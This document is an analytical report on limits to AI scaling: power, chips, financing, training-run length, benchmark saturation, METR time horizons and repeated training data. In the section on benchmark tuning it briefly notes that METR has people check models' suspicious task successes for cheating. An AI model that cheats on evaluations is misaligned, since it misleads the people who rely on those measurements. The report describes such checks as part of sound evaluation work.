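In 2024, the bottlenecks in AI chip production were high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor in one unit. Manufacturing the processors themselves was not a bottleneck. Epoch AI projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need computing power equivalent to nearly 20 million H100 chips, and the median projection allowed the equivalent of 100 million for the largest run in 2030.

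Under the formula in the previous section, a compute-optimal run of this size would need about 820 trillion tokens of data, nearly three times Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate of the effective stock of public text. Epoch AI closed the gap by counting images and video, which brought its estimate to between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens. Its conclusion therefore depends on substitutes for text, even though it leaves out synthetic data.

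The last limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall, comes from the time signals take to travel between chips. A model processes training text in batches, and each batch must pass through the model's layers one after another, forward to make predictions and backward to work out the adjustments. Each layer requires eight steps of at least 13.7 millionths of a second, or about 110 millionths in total. A model with 100 layers therefore needs at least 11 thousandths of a second per batch, however many chips the developer has. This delay hardly matters today, but larger models have more layers and need more text. Larger batches help, but beyond a certain size they improve the model little more than smaller ones would.

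| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, with power as the first limit and chips as the second, so the historical trend could continue through the decade. The 2030 figure is lower than the middle of most of the ranges because a run has to satisfy every limit at once. If a run had a 70% chance of satisfying each of four independent limits, it would have only a 24% chance of satisfying all four. Epoch AI's limits are partly linked, since a boom that pays for chip factories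 would probably pay for power stations too. The combined odds are therefore better than they would be if the limits were independent.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reached a similar figure by extending the growth of the largest computing clusters. If that growth continues, the leading cluster in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. This agreement partly supports the estimate of what the run would need, but it isn't evidence that anyone will be able to supply it.

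### Training runs cannot keep getting longer

The power estimate assumed that training runs would become three times as long. Llama 3.1 took 72 days, so a run three times as long would take 216 days, or about seven months. Developers have an economic reason not to make runs much longer than that. Chips and training methods improve during a run, so a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake one who started earlier.

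A simple model shows where the balance lies. Suppose that a run must end on a fixed date, and that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g* but the developer is stuck with those available at the start. A run of length *t* then achieves a result proportional to

$$t\,e^{-gt}$$

which is greatest when *t* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times more computing per dollar. Then *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 a year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's published median.

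If the length of leading training runs kept growing 1.4-fold a year, it would reach this limit in May 2027. The 90% interval is wide, from August 2025 to September 2029, partly because the optimal run gets shorter as algorithms improve faster, and the speed of that progress is uncertain. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Based on growth rates since 2020, the share is closer to a fifth. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could compensate with more chips, but they would then need more power at any one time.

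### Larger investments take longer to build

Epoch AI raised another difficulty in September 2025. A laboratory that needs a few hundred chips can rent them within days, but one that needs several million has to wait for buildings, power stations and perhaps chip factories. Epoch AI gives these lead times:

| What expansion requires | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
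| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Lead time grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. Investors are unlikely to commit all the money at once because the returns are so uncertain. They will probably pay for one expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next, so the delays add up. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that figure was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would be possible around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

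This forecast is for a laboratory's total compute. The largest training run could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if the laboratory moved chips to it from other uses.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that investors wait. Customers may sign contracts before a data centre exists, and investors may come to trust forecasts of what larger models will earn. Builders can also shorten the delays. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size typically took one to two years. Epoch AI concedes that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase, but still expects a slowdown.

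Spending growth since then has shown no sign of a slowdown. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this money pays for capacity that suppliers decided to build earlier, so a slowdown would be late to appear in spending.

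### How a laboratory pays for more than it earns

Anthropic's expansion also tests the financial limit on compute growth. In November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind these plans and explains why investors were willing to lend it.

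The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Investors lend this money not to Anthropic but to a company set up for the purpose, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips. Broadcom, which makes money when Google deploys more TPUs, also covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

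The interest rates give some idea of what this guarantee is worth. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75%, and the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The difference overstates the value of Broadcom's support, because the lenders without a guarantee are also the last to be repaid. Still, they were willing to lend billions to a young company's project on those terms.

Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Developers build them and rent them to Fluidstack, a cloud company that provides the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Lenders put up most of this money before the buildings existed.

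Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right for the next year or two. Anthropic arranged much of the debt before its revenue rose above $47 billion a year in May 2026, and lenders have more reason to trust it now. Its borrowing is weaker evidence that developers could raise much larger sums. Broadcom wants to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way by 2028, together with Apollo and Blackstone, two of the investment firms behind the TPU loan. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would require nearly $700 billion of debt. The guarantees also depend on companies that sell to AI developers, so a fall in demand for AI could weaken the borrower and its guarantor at the same time.

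Large technology companies are less able than they were to pay for their capital spending from their own income. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the biggest owners of data centres, will reach $770 billion in 2026 and exceed $1 trillion in 2027. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the combined spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can borrow the difference, but further growth will then also depend on lenders' confidence.

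### How supply had grown by late 2026

Sales of new chips are the broadest measure of how fast supply is expanding. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Hints of a further slowdown were not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters to 2 million H100-equivalents, because Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips and the chips were more powerful.

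If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the largest training runs can grow fivefold a year only by taking a larger share of the world's chips, running for longer or using lower precision. That share can still rise, since Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI compute was probably not going to the leading laboratories. Once those laboratories use most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as total production.

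The installed base, meaning the chips that companies already own, is a better guide to whether 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is within reach. In January 2026 it exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If the base grew by half each year, it would reach 76 million by January 2030. The run would need 20 million, about a quarter of the total, which is within the 10% to 40% that Epoch AI thought one company could obtain. If the base grew 2.5-fold a year, the run would need only about 3% of it.

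But growth that fast would run into the power limit. If chips keep performing 1.28 times as many operations per watt each year, a base growing 2.5-fold a year needs almost twice as much power every year, reaching about 145 gigawatts by January 2030. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that American data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030. The rest of the world can supply some of the difference, and the forecast may have been too low, but the growth rate of chip sales will probably have to fall before the end of the decade.

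The size of the largest single site matters for training because chips in one place can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI found that the record size had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Its successor, Colossus 2, was due to reach 1.1 million in July 2026, and in November Epoch AI still described it as the world's largest AI data centre.

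Epoch AI's June 2026 list of planned sites has no larger one until October 2027. Several then follow quickly, and Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. The trend would give about 5.2 million by then, so the plans are three or four months behind it if the builders meet their dates. Hyperion is also some evidence against ever-longer lead times, because in September 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta to finish it in late 2029 or 2030. However, the two dates may refer to different stages of construction.

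These sites are large enough to keep training runs growing for some time. At 40% of peak speed and 16-bit precision, Colossus 2 could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in 8.6 months, twenty times the compute used to train Grok 4. Runs growing fivefold a year would reach that size around May 2027. Hyperion could complete a run of about 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by September 2028, which is close to what fourfold annual growth would require but less than half of what fivefold growth would. To stay on the fivefold trend, developers would have to use 8-bit precision, connect several sites, or both.

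Outsiders cannot check whether the laboratories are using their chips this way. Grok 4 was still the largest known run a year after its release, although the trend implied a run five times larger by then. Developers may have kept larger runs secret or needed the chips for experiments and customers, since demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

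The shortages of 2025 and 2026 largely match the 2024 forecast. Epoch AI found that memory and packaging, rather than processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more.

Power is harder to judge because no comparable measurement separates a shortage of electricity from a shortage of finished buildings. Epoch AI estimated that AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026, so suppliers had found a lot of power. But sites with a large grid connection and permits had become scarce enough that Anthropic and Fluidstack worked with several developers at once instead of waiting for one. Ruppel (2026), in the industry newsletter *Digital Power Digest*, names grid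 strain and local opposition among the binding constraints.

### Whether growth will slow after 2028

The most detailed case for a slowdown is *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay from spring 2025. It compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one OpenAI planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas. The planned system would be about 160 times faster, which works out to 3.55-fold growth a year. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.4 in that annual growth, and larger budgets account for the rest. The Abilene system would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. According to the essay, continuing the trend would take $140 billion in 2028, which is barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which is impossible unless AI has become far more useful by then.

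If budgets stop growing, compute will grow only as fast as chips improve, which is 1.4-fold a year. Compute would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and at the slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

The first part of this forecast has held up well. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach a million H100-equivalents that November, close to the 1.1 million that the essay implies. The rest depends on what happens when budgets stop growing. A reader commenting below the essay argues, based on chip supply, that the slowdown would be smaller. Factories would still produce perhaps 1.3 times as many chips each year as the year before, and each chip would be about 1.2 times as good, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year. The next 2,000-fold increase would then take about 17 years instead of 22.

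Lower prices could also help. Nvidia's profit makes up much of the price of an AI system, and that profit might shrink if demand grew more slowly. But according to a reply in the discussion, removing even 60% of the total cost would delay the slowdown by less than three years, and only once.

A stronger objection is that budgets may not stop growing in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue of $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. A laboratory that borrowed $140 billion at 5.75% and repaid it over five years would pay about $33 billion a year, less than Anthropic was already spending on compute in late 2026, so the 2028 system now looks affordable. The 2030 system would cost about $180 billion a year on the same terms. That is more than the two companies' combined revenue in 2026, but possible if their revenue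 keeps growing quickly. Epoch AI expects their revenue growth to slow as they approach the size of the world's largest companies.

Even with enough money, growth in training compute would probably slow by 2028 or soon after. By then training runs will probably have reached their best length, and the leading laboratories may be using most of the world's new chips. Compute for the largest run would then grow only about as fast as total supply, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year. To sustain that rate, the hyperscalers would have to raise their spending well beyond $1 trillion a year. Growth would fall to 1.4-fold a year only if budgets stopped growing altogether, and there was no evidence of that in 2026.

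Villalobos and colleagues expected public text to be fully used when training runs reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs will reach that size in mid-2028. If growth fell to 2.5-fold a year in July 2027, they would reach it in early 2029. If it fell to 1.4-fold, they would reach it in the second half of 2031.

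## How much room is left for measured capabilities to improve

People usually use test scores to judge how much an AI system can still improve. The room left depends on whether the system is compared with the maximum test score, the best human performance, or the best performance possible. A system that scores 97% has little room left on the test, but may have more room to improve by the other two standards.

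Suppose a chess book for beginners contains 100 puzzles, each with a checkmate in two moves. A simple program that tries every sequence of moves solves them all, so it has no headroom on the book, but it would still lose to a grandmaster. A modern chess engine also solves all 100 puzzles, and it beats every grandmaster, so its headroom to the best human is negative. Yet engines still lose to newer engines, so they can't be playing perfectly. The simple program and the engine get the same score on the book, so that score can't be used to work out how much either could improve at chess.

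### Why early scores do not reveal the ceiling

Scores on a test often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. The simplest curve with this shape is the logistic curve. If the score starts at *s*₀ and the ceiling is *K*, the score after *t* periods is

$$s(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \left(\frac{K}{s_0} - 1\right) 2^{-t}}$$

In this version, the odds (the score divided by the distance left to the ceiling) double every period. All the curves in the table start at 1%.

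| Periods | Ceiling 100%, odds double | Ceiling 50%, odds double | Ceiling 50%, odds grow 2.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 39.3% | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| 9 | 83.8% | 45.6% | 48.7% |

After three periods, halving the ceiling lowers the score by only half a point. A test would need more than 10,000 questions for that difference to be twice the sampling error. After six periods the gap is 11 points, which a test with a few hundred questions can detect, but by then the curve with the lower ceiling has passed its steepest point.

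Forecasters also have to estimate how fast the odds grow, which makes the ceiling harder to estimate. A curve with a 50% ceiling and slightly faster growth reaches almost the same score after six periods as a curve with a 100% ceiling. Three periods later, the two scores differ by 35 percentage points.

The estimated ceiling also depends on the choice of curve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted logistic and Gompertz curves to the best scores on major tests. Both curves are S-shaped, but a logistic curve is steepest at 50% of its ceiling and a Gompertz curve at 37%. If progress is fastest at a score of 30%, a logistic curve implies a ceiling of 60% and a Gompertz curve implies one of 82%.

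Even a long flat stretch does not prove that scores have reached a ceiling. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks (standard tests) in language and computer vision. They sorted 1,079 records of how the best score changed over time into three groups. Scores rose steadily in 460 records and soon levelled off near their maximum in 378. In the other 241, they hardly moved for a long time and then jumped.

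### An S-curve that failed within weeks

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI systems on a scale with no upper limit. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Starting in 2019, the time horizons of leading models doubled about every seven months.

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve was at least as plausible as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models and found its steepest point on 6 June 2025, which would mean that progress was already slowing. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the fit implied a ceiling of roughly four and a half hours at most.

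Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, after a correction in March, was about 12 hours. METR had by then moved to a larger set of tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 3 hours and 34 minutes. Adjusted for that change, the preprint's implied ceiling would still be only about seven hours.

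The S-curve had fitted the earlier data well, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. However, Ge and colleagues measured errors in raw time, so a 10% error for GPT-5 counted more than a 100% error for GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes. The last few models therefore largely determined the fit. METR had warned on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that small differences in the data lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling while growth is still exponential.

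Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, and did not claim to have ruled out exponential growth. Their second model makes the point better. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic abilities and one for reasoning, the step-by-step problem solving that developers began to train for in 2024. As the first curve levels off, the second drives the growth, so the product can look exponential for years. This model stays close to METR's old trend until about July 2026 and then flattens unless there is another breakthrough.

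Forecasters who expected exponential growth were also too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, or around 40 hours. The same account gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and cover only a short time after July, so they are weak evidence against the second model's plateau. They do show that progress up to that point was much faster than either curve had implied.

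### Ceilings below 100%

Errors in a test's answer key may keep the highest achievable score below 100%. Epoch AI's FrontierMath contains original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

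Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, and removed 7. If all 19 faults had caused the scoring program to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. A curve fitted to the earlier scores with a ceiling of 100% could therefore have set the ceiling 38 points too high. A score above the true ceiling would have been suspicious, since a system could only reach it by reproducing mistakes in the answer key.

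Another limit is *E*, the part of a language model's loss that can't be removed. As with test scores, researchers can only estimate this limit by extrapolating, here from models whose loss is still above *E*. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69, which Besiroglu and colleagues corrected to 1.82. The Chinchilla model has about 50% more room to improve with the original constants than with the corrected ones.

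Even if we knew *E* exactly, we would not know how useful a model can become. Much of what makes text unpredictable is arbitrary, such as whether a writer chose "big" or "large", or which of several valid proofs a mathematician wrote down. A model doesn't need to guess these choices to write well or prove the theorem. After pre-training, developers also train models to solve problems correctly, and *E* does not measure that ability. A model could therefore be close to the limit for predicting text and still have a lot of room to improve at mathematics.

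### How quickly tests fill up

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini that month and 0% for most other leading models. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%. GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*).

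In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The first and last scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can explain only part of the rise of more than 90 points.

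Scores on the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests, in which a solver must work out unfamiliar rules, approached the maximum at a similar speed. Reasoning models scored in the single digits on ARC-AGI-2 when the foundation released it in March 2025. In February 2026, Google announced a score of 84.6% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In the foundation's own results, the best score was 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026, 30.2% in July (Claude Opus 5) and 62.7% on 3 September (GPT-6 Astra). The odds, meaning the score divided by its shortfall from 100%, doubled about every three weeks in both intervals. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the March and July scores, would therefore have predicted the September score well, though nobody could have known in March that this was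 the right curve.

The foundation also published a second score for Astra that day, 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and carries out its moves. The 62.7% score came from a standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different developers. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory. Measured in odds, changing the harness improved the score more than all the progress since March, although small changes in a score this close to 100% greatly change the odds. So ARC-AGI-3 has 37 points of headroom left for comparing models, but almost none for measuring what the best combination of model and software can do.

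*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* examined 60 language tests for a broader picture. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

*S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error SE, which means the test no longer separates the leaders. *S* was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 tests. Of the tests less than two years old, 43% had already reached this level, compared with 55% of those older than five years.

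These percentages depend heavily on how the study accounts for the number of questions in a test. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, it uses the square root of that number to calculate the error, so it treats a test with 400 questions as if it had 20. If the best model scores 90% on that test and the fifth-best 84%, *S* is 0.73 and the test counts as highly saturated. With all 400 questions, *S* is 0.002 and the test separates the models easily. When the study used the full number as a check, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category, though their order hardly changed. Its ranking of tests is therefore more reliable than its claim that nearly half are saturated.

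Developers have stopped reporting scores on many older tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a test on which several leading models had passed 90%. It cautions that a company may also leave out a test because of cost or an unflattering result.

### How METR ran out of tasks

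A time horizon can grow without limit, but the tasks used to measure it only go up to a certain length. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to constrain the upper end of the estimate. The central estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

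METR had tried to prepare for this in January by enlarging the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increasing the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A month later, its progress report described the new suite as nearly saturated. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

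In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that were unreliable. It added no more models until November. This gap doesn't show whether AI had stopped improving. METR ended it with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

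A constant doubling time for AI time horizons does not have to mean constant progress, because some doublings in task length add much less difficulty than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They allowed difficulty to rise with task length along a flexible curve, where METR had assumed a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

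Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software tasks, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. When METR ran out of software tasks, models were still well short of human performance on other kinds of work.

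### What harder tests cost

Harder tests add headroom, just as new sources add to the stock of text, but they take time to produce. METR called for longer tasks in February 2026 and published results from them in November. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to almost the maximum, on its more favourable harness, in less time than that.

Most of the cost is human labour. METR typically pays about four professionals to attempt each task to measure how long it takes. This requires 32 hours of work for an eight-hour task and 160 hours, about a month of one person's working time, for a 40-hour task. If horizons double every four months, the tasks needed to test the newest models become eight times longer every year, and timing each one takes eight times as much work. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR already lacks valid measured times for 29% of its tasks and uses an expert's estimate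 instead. Cotra points out that METR relies on such estimates more often for the longest tasks.

Running the test takes effort too. METR runs each model six times on every task and has people check suspicious successes for cheating, which takes at least one to two weeks. FrontierMath mainly requires expert knowledge. Specialists wrote and vetted its problems, but Epoch AI later had to fix or remove 147 of the 350.

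Designers can make a test last longer by making it hard enough that models score low at first. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch. If the odds of a correct answer double every period and the ceiling is 100%, scores that start at 80% reach 90% in just over one period, while those that start at 10% take about six periods and those that start at 0.1% take about thirteen. However, on a test with 100 questions, a true success rate of 0.1% usually appears as zero, so for the first few periods nobody can tell whether models are improving.

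### Progress or tuning to the test

A new test with low scores also gives developers a target. Ott and colleagues observe that benchmarks influence research as well as measure it, because record scores bring recognition. A developer can write practice problems in the same style, train a model on them, and adapt its software to the format. Publishing low scores therefore helps to raise them, one example of how a measurement or forecast can change what it describes.

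METR's chart was vulnerable to this because a model's standing depended on only about 14 tasks in the range that mattered, according to *How to game the METR plot*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed everything between two and four hours. A developer could have raised that estimate substantially by improving a model's performance on a few of the longer tasks.

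There is direct evidence that tuning or leaked answers have distorted some scores. In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well models fix bugs in real software. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also found that at least 59% of 138 often-failed problems had checks that rejected correct solutions. Seeing problems in training could raise models' scores on this test, while the faulty checks could lower them.

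FrontierMath offers a better way to look for tuning. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held out the other 20. If OpenAI had trained on the 28, its models should have done better on them, but GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20 held-out problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were also held out. The held-out problems may have been easier, and this comparison can't detect practice on similar problems, but memorised answers did not produce these scores.

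Keeping a test's questions secret does not seem to leave models more room to improve on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, though only 4 of the 60 tests were private. The result is consistent with models having learned to do the tasks, but also with developers having prepared them for the test format. Tests with more questions stayed useful longer, as did tests written by experts, although the comparison for expert-written tests is less clear because the tests differed in age.

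There is strong evidence of real progress on problems with checkable answers. Models reached near-top scores on test after test made up of new problems, including ones the models' developers had never seen. It is less clear how far these gains extend beyond such problems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them, and that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons in everyday research work. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

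METR's November update supports part of this argument. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update included tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics by checking millions of answers automatically, but they can't check automatically whether a research idea is good. Room to improve in these areas may therefore last longer, and it will be harder to measure because people have to judge every answer.

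## Repeating text and replacing it with other data

The forecast that developers will use up public text around 2028 assumes that nothing can replace fresh text. Developers could instead train on the same text again, on text written by models, on code, images and video, or on tasks whose answers a program can check. The more fresh text a substitute replaces, the longer it postpones the run-out date.

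The exchange rate of a substitute is the number of fresh tokens that one of its tokens is worth. Suppose a developer adds *S* substitute tokens to *U* fresh ones, and the resulting model is as good as one trained on *F* fresh tokens. The exchange rate is then

$$q = \frac{F - U}{S}$$

An exchange rate between new text and a substitute, such as repeated text, always applies to a particular skill. A second pass over a chemistry textbook may improve a model's grammar almost as much as a new book would, but the model can't learn reactions from it that the book leaves out. Most of the studies below measure loss on unseen web text, so their exchange rates apply to predicting ordinary prose.

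If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, a substitute postpones the run-out date by ln(1 + *qS*/*U*)/ln 2.4 years, where *U* is the amount of fresh text, *S* is the amount of substitute data and *q* is the substitute's quality relative to fresh text. A substitute as plentiful and as good as fresh text adds about nine and a half months. To postpone the date by five years, developers would need substitutes equivalent to nearly 80 times all the fresh text they have.

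### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes. They assumed that a model learns a fixed fraction of what is left to learn from a text on each pass, so every repeat is worth a little less than the one before. Adding up the repeats gives approximately

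$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

*D*′ is the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have been worth as much. *U* is the number of unique tokens, and *R* is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. *R*\* determines how quickly repeats lose their value, and a fit to 182 of the runs put it at 15.4. Four passes mean three repeats, so

$$D' = U + 15.4\,U\left(1 - e^{-3/15.4}\right) \approx 3.7\,U$$

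| Passes | Worth in fresh text | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 *U* | 0.97 *U* |
| 4 | 3.7 *U* | 0.85 *U* |
| 16 | 10.6 *U* | 0.39 *U* |
| 40 | 15.2 *U* | 0.08 *U* |
| No limit | 16.4 *U* | 0 |

Forty passes over the same text take ten times as much compute as four passes but are worth only about four times as much. A direct comparison supports the figures at the top of the table. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

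The bottom of the table is less reliable. With enough passes, a model starts to overfit, meaning that it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. The formula can't represent this, because *D*′ never falls as *R* rises. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and excluded outlying runs with overfitting from the fit.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text without using the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. They trained models of each size for one pass on datasets of many sizes, then looked up how much fresh text gave the same loss as each repeated run. A token on the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.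 The formula implies that this takes about 25 passes. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that allowed the comparison, the model ended up worse than after a single pass over the same text.

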